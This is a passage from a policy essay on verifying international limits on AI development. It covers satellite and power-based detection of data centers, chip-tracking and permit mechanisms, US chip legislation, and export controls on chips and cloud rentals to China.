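Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026, *How to Catch a GPU*) conclude that satellites can reliably detect a data center above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A data center with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

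Their 10-megawatt figure rests on one test. Joshua Clymer's classifier for satellite images found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and a better classifier might find smaller sites.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for a government to check one by one. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a steady load around the clock, so they would add false leads. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100 chips. A foreign government would also have to get the utility's cooperation or steal its records.

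### From megawatts to chips

Suppose an analyst concludes from the substation and cooling plant that a data center can draw 200 megawatts. The number of chips inside follows from a few assumptions:

1. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses take part of the power. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.4 times that of its computing equipment, or 1.2 times at companies such as Google and Amazon. Dividing 200 by 1.4 leaves 143 megawatts.
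2. The chips are H100s. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each with their share of the server.
3. Other computing equipment adds 14%, which is Epoch AI's standard allowance. Each chip then accounts for 1.48 kilowatts.
4. Dividing 143 megawatts by 1.48 kilowatts gives about 96,000 chips.

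If the operator were Google or Amazon, the first assumption would change and the answer would be about 112,000. Under the original assumptions, an error of up to a factor of 1.4 in the power estimate would put the answer anywhere from 69,000 to 135,000.

The type of chip matters as much. Analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's performance. By Epoch AI's figures, Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment and New Carlisle has about 790. The same 143 megawatts would provide 177,000 H100-equivalents with Abilene's chips and 113,000 with New Carlisle's. The method gives the right order of magnitude, which is enough to tell a frontier data center from a university cluster.

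An analyst estimating capacity from electricity bills would also have to adjust the figure upward, because average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. The bills for this 200-megawatt site would show an average of 120 to 160 megawatts.

These figures don't show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Epoch AI often does not know who uses a site, let alone what they use it for. Its page *Google Omaha*, for example, lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as "speculative."

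A site could both serve customers and train a model without any visible change. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assumed for the draft treaty, the 96,000 chips in the example would reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. Their owner could break the limit in one evening and serve customers the rest of the year, and the annual electricity bill would look the same. A training run a hundred times larger would take 12 days.

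Network traffic gives better evidence, because chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, while AI agents that only output text could work with 100 kilobytes a second. But someone has to tap those cables inside the building, which requires the owner's consent or a spy.

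### How large a hidden project could be

Chip sales give a rough upper limit on how many chips a hidden project could have. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think analysts could trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

A single hidden cluster could contain at most a million H100s, and probably none comes close. That many chips would need about 1.3 gigawatts before cooling, more than any site in Epoch AI's database. Koopmanschap and Barten consider even 100,000 chips difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

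The nonprofit AI Futures Project arrives at a similar scale. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Inspectors would start with the huge data centers and use manufacturers' customer records to find the rest. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about the scenario, reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. The scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has about 200 million.

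In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones. Their claim depends on the open projects continuing, and MIRI's draft treaty would stop them. Under that treaty, even 100,000 hidden chips could produce AI far more capable than any legal competitor's. The AI Futures Project also treats its figures as provisional. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

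A hidden project also needs a hidden supply of electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might secretly power 100,000 H100s without using the public grid. Chips are also becoming more efficient, with computation per watt growing about 1.6 times each year. If that continued, a cluster as powerful as one that needs 130 megawatts today would need less than 10 in about five and a half years, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably.

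Hiding a data center under the sea would be difficult, mainly because it would be hard to repair. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied whether a state could train a model on the seabed using the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. Seawater would cool the chips well, and cables could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts required. But when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, and technicians cannot replace a faulty part in a sealed capsule underwater.

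A well-funded state could install many spare parts and accept long delays. Once the capsules were running in deep or rough water, satellites would probably not detect their heat. But the state would first have to build pressure vessels in large shipyards and lay power cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay them. Teague and colleagues think a state would more probably use an underground site or a site disguised as a factory.

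There is less published evidence on how long a project could stay hidden. Construction on land usually takes months or years, and satellite images reveal most during this stage. If the site escapes notice until it opens, the project may need to hide for only a little longer. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's limit in about 28 hours, although a training run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster nearly four months. A chip registry could shorten the search by showing that chips were missing before anyone knew where they were.

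An owner could also spread a project across many small clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* warns that the draft treaty, which exempts the smallest clusters from registration, does not adequately address many of them working together. The owner would have to move data between clusters over slower connections, but no building would stand out.

### What inspectors could learn, and what they would reveal

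Inspectors can check for things that satellites cannot see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that inspectors look for hidden rooms in declared data centers, use cameras to ensure that nobody removes chips, and compare each site with suppliers' records. They could also visit suspicious buildings identified by other sources. The paper acknowledges that these methods would work poorly against a well-hidden site with strong security.

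Chips could also report their own location, but a government would still need to know what they were computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taking a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a cluster. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data change, and inspectors could later use it to test the owner's account of what the cluster had done. A gateway would block attempts to smuggle out results in the timing or format of messages. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has done so.

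*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft by Cankaya of MIRI, argues that governments could not rely on aggregate figures, such as total training computation or the split between training models and serving them to users. It proposes more detailed checks that operators could add to existing data centers without exposing their secrets.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach would require special verification hardware in each data center. It would also need a separate data center, checked by both sides, to analyze the evidence without disclosing it.

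Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful that states would accept such checks. In a chapter of a 2025 volume on the AGI race from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look much the same, and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors might have to examine algorithms, training data and how a country uses its models, which would expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a power plant reveals little else about a country's military.

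Their argument applies most strongly to agreements about what AI systems may do. Inspectors need less information to verify a limit on training runs, because they must know how much computation took place but not how the algorithm works. But Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that records of this computation could show how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its shortages are and which sites do military work. A rival could also store the records and analyze them later with better AI.

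Daley worries that these problems reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts inspections, so its rival becomes less certain that it is complying and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis may make this worse, because the tools that detect cheating also extract secrets from harmless data. He wants both sides to test in advance what each monitoring system would reveal, and to let the inspected country check what inspectors collect and keep.

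Even with better instruments, a government would still have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to carry recognizable marks or run on distinct hardware. This might make AI weapons easier to monitor, but it would do little to stop a company from building AGI, because a commercial project would count as civilian.

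Verification should also detect cheating before the cheater gains a meaningful advantage, according to Wasil and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the owner has copied the weights, they can no longer prevent the model from existing. Daley therefore favors checks during training.

Even a perfect record of computation measures capability only indirectly, because algorithms keep improving. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities after training if its owner lets it use more computation on each problem.

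### The observability objection to MAIM

Deterrence by sabotage faces these difficulties without agreed inspections, at least at first. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that poor information could cause MAIM to fail in two ways. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new design that brought China close to superintelligence, and do nothing.

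Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply is that any race has this problem. That is true, but under MAIM, governments are supposed to act on the information. In the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps also thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI would be dangerous, but her remedy is faster and more open development.

The first specific problem Arnold raises is that compute, chips and data centers may be poor measures of progress. He cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developers achieved so much with comparatively modest resources. He wants governments to also track algorithms, architectures and more efficient use of data.

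Hendrycks and Khoja set their red line at recursion, so they do not rely on chip counts. This helps avoid the false alarm over stockpiled chips, because a large order of chips is not a recursion. It helps less with the missed breakthrough, because a government would have to see inside the laboratory to recognize a recursion.

The second problem is speed. Arnold fears that a project could go from a breakthrough to superintelligence before its rivals understood what had happened. A government that expected this might attack on weak evidence because waiting seemed more dangerous.

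Hendrycks and Khoja say that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If that proves too optimistic, governments could agree on earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety and monitor them with inspections. But an earlier line would catch more harmless projects, as Abecassis's would, and if the inspections did not yet exist, the original problem would remain.

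The third problem Arnold raises is that AI research takes place in many companies and locations. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, and so are several in China. He argues that American laboratories are easier to infiltrate because their security is lax, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a state with extensive powers of surveillance. But China publishes many of its models, which partly makes up for American analysts' disadvantage.

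Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this point directly. Their closest reply is that frontier data centers are large and give off a lot of heat. This does help a government locate the compute, as Epoch AI's work confirms, but it helps much less with finding an algorithm that a few researchers are developing in one of a dozen offices.

Finally, espionage can itself cause a confrontation. A spy who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may steal the method too, and the victim cannot know which the spy came for. Both countries would also have reason to hide their progress or spread false information about it.

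Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already do this spying, and that inspections could eventually supplement it. Their first point is sound, since abandoning MAIM would not end espionage. But Vaynman and Volpe think states will resist inspections for the same reason they resist spies.

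## Whether limits built into chips would hold

A government that cannot put inspectors in a rival's data center might get some of the same control through features built into the chips or their firmware, the software that starts and runs them. These features are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some only report how a chip is used and leave the response to a government. Others restrict its use and could stop it from working, which makes these features much more powerful but also much harder to sell.

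| Mechanism | How it works | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | A server times the chip's reply and works out how far away it can be | Prototype on Nvidia's H100; Nvidia has related software in use |
| Expiring licence | The chip stops or slows unless it receives a new signed permit | Proposed |
| Cluster limit | The chip exchanges data at full speed only with a few others | Nvidia has sold chips with slower links; lists of permitted partners are a proposal |
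| Signed record | The chip keeps a count of its work that the owner cannot alter | Chips can sign their identity and configuration; signed accounts of training are a proposal |
| Remote disabling | The manufacturer or a regulator sends a command that shuts the chip down | Proposed; Nvidia says its chips have no such feature |

### Working out where a chip is

A location check needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signal travels there and back, so the chip can be no farther away than

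*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

where *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* the time for the round trip. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds for each direction, and the chip is within 1,500 km. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which brings the limit down to about 1,000 km.

The owner can delay the reply or send it by a longer route, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look nearer, the reply would have to arrive sooner, and no signal can travel faster than light. The chip also cannot prepare its answer early, because the answer depends on a random number it has not yet received. This reasoning holds only if the key never leaves the chip. Otherwise, a machine closer to the server could answer in its place. The server's timing must also be trustworthy, since someone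 who controls the landmark server can report any time they like.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could shorten a chip's reply times with fast private connections, such as "dark fiber", cable that carries no public traffic. This matters when distance estimates are based on ordinary internet speeds. Internet traffic takes detours and waits at routers, so an operator might assume that signals effectively cover only 100,000 km a second and conclude that a chip with a 20-millisecond reply is within 1,000 km. Over a direct fibre line, it could be 2,000 km away. Even an estimate based on fibre speed can fail if part of the route is a radio link, because radio travels through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. Only the vacuum speed is a physical limit, and using it means accepting a larger area where the chip could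 be.

The size of the circle matters more in some countries than in others. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule China out only if the chip replied in under a millisecond. Processing in the chip and the network could easily take longer than that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how measurements from several servers can narrow the area. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of servers near places with a high risk of smuggling.

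A slow reply proves little, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer the Singapore server could be in Beijing, or in Singapore behind a congested connection. Governments would have to follow up slow or missing replies in other ways, such as an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest ordering the owner to deliver a particular chip to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would work even if the chip were switched off.

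The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. But it works only on chips that are running and connected, so it cannot track them in transit or in a warehouse.

### Permits, smaller clusters and signed accounts

Unlike a location check, an operating licence could stop a chip from computing. CNAS (2024) proposed operating licences for enforcement in cases such as illegally acquired chips. In the expiring version, a secure part of the chip checks for a valid permit signed by a regulator or manufacturer. When the permit runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it gets another. An owner can defeat a location check by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but a licensed chip would then not get its next permit.

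The longer a permit lasts, the more computation an owner could do before it ran out. With a 90-day permit, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could do about 77 times the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft treaty allows for one training run. A one-day permit would keep the cluster just below that limit, but even a short failure of the licensing system could then stop legitimate work. The regulator could also issue permits for a set number of operations, which would limit the computation directly.

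Limits on clusters target the large amounts of data that chips exchange during a training run. A simple version slows every connection between chips. Nvidia did this with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market whose chip-to-chip links ran at less than half the normal speed. DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s after its engineers adapted the software to the slower links.

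A stricter version would let each chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of others, identified by their keys. With groups of 256 chips, a data center with 100,000 chips could still serve customers, but it would consist of about 390 separate clusters. At the chip speed assumed in the draft treaty, one group would need about six weeks to reach 10²⁴ operations. Software is again the weak point, because the less data a training method has to move, the more easily an owner can combine the groups over slow connections.

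Signed records would leave the clusters intact and let their owner prove what the clusters had been used for. CNAS proposes using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the owner cannot read or change. It could confirm how much computation or which data a training run used, without revealing the data. The records would not cover undeclared chips.

Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, can already confirm cryptographically that a chip from its two latest generations is genuine and has the right configuration, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also collects figures on how busy the chips are and how much data they exchange, which could help distinguish training a model from running one for customers. But the data center's operator installs and manages the program that gathers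 these figures, so a regulator would need a version that the operator couldn't secretly feed false data.

Remote disabling would be the most drastic limit. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses remotely locking down chips, or throttling some of their abilities, if they turn up in forbidden places. The command has to reach the chip, though, so an owner could avoid it by unplugging the network cable. An expiring permit doesn't have this problem, because the chip stops working if it receives no renewal.

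### What American law would require

American legislators have focused mainly on tracking where chips are. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored that May, deals mainly with tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026.

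That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, so the department could satisfy the law without any new hardware. It could order stronger mechanisms after a study, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that these might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes. She is a blogger with no legal training, but she quotes the deadlines from the committee's text.

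She also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Even a surprise visit can fail. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works. A replica could not sign a random number with the missing chip's key.

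The act was not yet law in early December 2026. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Bloomberg). Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. If it does so again this month, the act's basic requirement would take effect by the end of 2027. Two companion measures restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, and a Commerce Department rule from November restricts Chinese companies' remote use of large clusters abroad.

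### Nvidia, Beijing and the kill switch

The US semiconductor industry's trade association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

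Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In December 2025, Reuters revealed that the company had developed software that could estimate which country a chip was in from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Installing it was optional. In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring it for new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, and on November 30 it extended the requirement to specialized AI cloud companies everywhere outside the United States. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits or what will happen to a company that refuses.

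Nvidia rejects any off-switch. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can only observe, so Nvidia could see a chip in a forbidden country but could not turn it off. Nvidia publishes the software's source code so that customers can check what it does.

Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to make this promise. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that there were any backdoors, and in August its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that selling the H20 to China was no security threat (Space Daily, 2025).

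No public evidence showed that the H20 had a backdoor, and Beijing had its own reason to raise doubts, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the concern was reasonable. American legislators were openly discussing ways to track exported chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting, and a buyer cannot easily inspect billions of transistors for a feature the seller denies. If Nvidia's assurance is true, it also means that the United States has no built-in way to track or disable the chips China has already bought.

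### Old chips, tampering and stolen keys

Chips already sold are the most immediate gap. Nvidia's software works on H100s, so some of them could at least report their location, but somebody would have to install it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a government would first have to find the old chips, through declarations, spies or whistleblowers. Building the feature into new chips avoids the search, but those chips would take more than a year to make up most of the world's compute.

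Advocates can reply that old chips lose importance as new ones arrive. If the world's total computing power doubled every year, the chips in use today would provide an eighth of it after three years. That helps a government that wants to keep a rival from catching up, but it is much less help in enforcing a fixed limit on training, because a hidden cluster of old chips can still do as much computation as before.

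Owners also have physical access to the chips, and a state can give them to a well-equipped laboratory. How many chips the laboratory can unlock depends on the kind of weakness it finds. If every chip has its own key, and extracting the key means taking the chip apart, the owner of 100,000 chips would have to repeat the work 100,000 times. But a flaw in the firmware could unlock all of them at once. The manufacturer could fix the flaw with an update, but the owner would refuse to install it unless the next permit required it.

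Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. This is a good argument for using location checks to stop smugglers, who have to make a profit, but a government that believes superintelligence will decide its future would pay far more than any smuggler.

An off-switch would also attract outside attackers. Someone who took control of it could shut down commercial data centers around the world, along with any hospital or bank that relied on them. Expiring permits reduce this danger because the chips have no stop command, so an attacker would have to block renewals until the current permits ran out. Longer permits would leave more time to repair the system, but they would also let a forbidden project continue for longer. Someone who stole the signing key could issue permits to smuggled chips, though several institutions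 could each hold part of the key so that no single theft was enough. Many foreign buyers would still worry most about the American government, which could use the switch lawfully.

These worries could drive buyers to other suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares the pending bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under weapons export rules. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

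The satellite comparison is reasonable, but the Huawei figures are weak evidence about tracking. Huawei made those sales before any tracking law existed, and in China, where American export controls and Beijing's policy already favored it. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf face a different choice. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that verification would let the United States ship more chips to countries it only partly trusts. Such a country might accept a location check in return for better chips, but it would be less willing to accept a switch that Washington could use in any future quarrel.

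### Whom the limits could bind

Smugglers are the easiest to hinder. Huang told senators that Nvidia chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). A location check lets the seller keep track of a chip after several resales. If a thousand chips in Malaysia stop responding to the checks, the company that bought them has to explain why and may lose its next delivery. But the final buyer in China can still run the chips offline for years, so location checks reduce the supply of smuggled chips without stopping a project that already has them.

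A buyer without its own chip industry depends on its supplier for new generations of chips, but not much for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which had to replace only about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a country cut off from all deliveries would still have almost 98% of its chips after five years. Expiring permits would give the supplier much more power over the buyer, because withholding renewal could stop the whole cluster within days or weeks. A dependent buyer's project could stay halted until the supplier renewed the permits or the buyer broke the protection. A buyer that foresaw this would have good reason to look for chips that don't need permits before starting its project.

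China can already make such chips, though not as many or as good as it would like. American law cannot make Huawei build a permit system into its chips, so the United States would need China's agreement, and China would ask for the same limits on American chips. Both countries would have to monitor chip factories to make sure that none shipped unrestricted chips. Each would also want to examine the other's design, because a government would be unlikely to let its most important industry depend on a mechanism that only its rival understood.

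If they reached that stage, expiring permits would address a weakness of the draft treaty, which lets members keep their AI chips. A country that expelled the inspectors would still have its data centers but would get no new permits, which would give the other members time to respond. The amount of time would depend on how quickly the country's engineers could defeat the protection. They could start in secret, on chips they already owned, years before the country left the agreement.

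## Whether cutting off chips and cloud access stops a project

Suppliers can cut off a project without its consent and without modifying any chips. This works only if the project cannot make, smuggle or rent what it cannot buy. Chinese companies have done all three since the United States began restricting their access to AI chips in 2022, so their experience is the best evidence of how much denial can hinder a determined state.

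### Where a supplier can cut the chain

The United States restricts four things that a Chinese AI project might want from abroad.

| What the supplier withholds | What the project loses | When it takes effect | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | The means to make advanced chips in large numbers | Over years, as factories fail to expand | Machines already installed, Chinese-made tools |
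| High-bandwidth memory | A part that every leading AI chip needs | Within months, once stocks run out | Stockpiles, Chinese-made memory |
| Finished chips | Growth, since the chips it already owns keep working | When it next tries to expand | Smuggling, weaker chips that remain legal, Chinese chips |
| Rented computing | The use of chips it never owned | At once | Other providers, intermediaries |

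High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the most advanced HBM. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A Chinese company that could design a good processor would still need the memory and the machines.

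Most of these suppliers are not American. The US government restricts their exports by claiming jurisdiction over goods they make with American technology, software or equipment. A December 2024 rule extended this jurisdiction to more foreign-made items and added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). These controls work best when allied governments cooperate, because a Dutch company choosing between American and Dutch law will want its own government's support.

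### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, covered advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips that stayed just inside the limits. The 2023 version also required licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that this requirement still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026).

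In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration never enforced it, and later loosened the controls on China by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best at the time. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed H200 applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Among other things, exports to China may not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips first.

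Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. American officials approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved chips would have filled almost nine clusters of 100,000 chips each. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of them had shipped by May. By August, ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

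Beijing caused much of the delay. It let in small batches but withheld approval for large imports because it did not want Chinese companies to depend on American technology. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who say about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. That number is hard to reconcile with other evidence. A senior American official called exports "minimal" in July, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips of the H200's generation for the quarter that ended on October 25. If that had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the H200's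 price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the stockpile was smaller than the two people said.

In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why. The United States still permits H200 sales to China in principle, but Nvidia is not selling them there, and Beijing would probably not let many in. Chinese companies can still buy weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million units of an Nvidia graphics card that complies with the rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

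Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act, which its sponsors expect to pass with the annual defense bill, would bar sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. A companion bill, the Match Act, would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then impose controls on foreign toolmakers. Eastland reports that shortly before the final text, legislators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission. Advanced machines need regular maintenance, so a ban could have reduced the output of China's existing factories.

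### Renting a chip abroad

A Chinese company could use restricted chips without importing them. A Malaysian data center would buy the chips, and engineers in Beijing would rent time on them, send their data and code over the internet, and download the finished model weights. Export law mainly governs where goods go and who receives them. The chips would stay in Malaysia, and most lawyers thought the Beijing company was receiving only a service.

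The 2023 controls forbade sending chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. They did not state whether that included renting out the chips' computing power, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of American AI chips. BIS now says the 2023 wording always covered data centers used mainly by Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable.

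BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, explicitly covers future rentals. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One H200 counts for 15,832 units, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

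The threshold is low enough to prevent a frontier training run in one place. At the chip speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, 757 H200s would take about 15 days to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A run a hundred times larger would take more than four years. A customer could rent just under the threshold from each of many unconnected data centers, but would then have to train across slow links between them.

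Enforcement depends on customer identification, and the seller has to carry it out at one remove:

1. The data center asks each customer who owns or controls it, directly or indirectly, so that a Chinese company cannot hide behind a subsidiary or spinoff.
2. It adds up the computing power that its Chinese customers can use.
3. It gives the chip seller enough information to check this.
4. If it refuses or cannot provide the information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, and the seller needs a licence or a satisfactory explanation before it ships.

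A data center that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the requirement applies to whoever changes the use. Data centers that were already renting to Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing access to future American chips. Losing that access would seriously hurt a company that wants to expand, but it would put little pressure on an owner content with the chips it has.

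The rule has other gaps. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those for videos or products, so a provider has to determine what its customer is really running. It doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on some model weights, so the best chance to stop the transfer of a new model is to prevent its training.

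The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority to regulate remote access directly. The House passed it in January 2026, but it is not one of the three export control bills that congressional leaders have agreed to add to the defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act is one of the three, and it also contains provisions against Chinese use of advanced chips abroad. Until Congress acts, the November rule regulates cloud access indirectly, through the sale and use of the chips.

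Before the rule, renting may have supplied more computing power than legal imports. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is roughly five times Nvidia's annualized licensed sales to China, based on its last reported quarter. The forecast is an analyst's estimate, and Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips.

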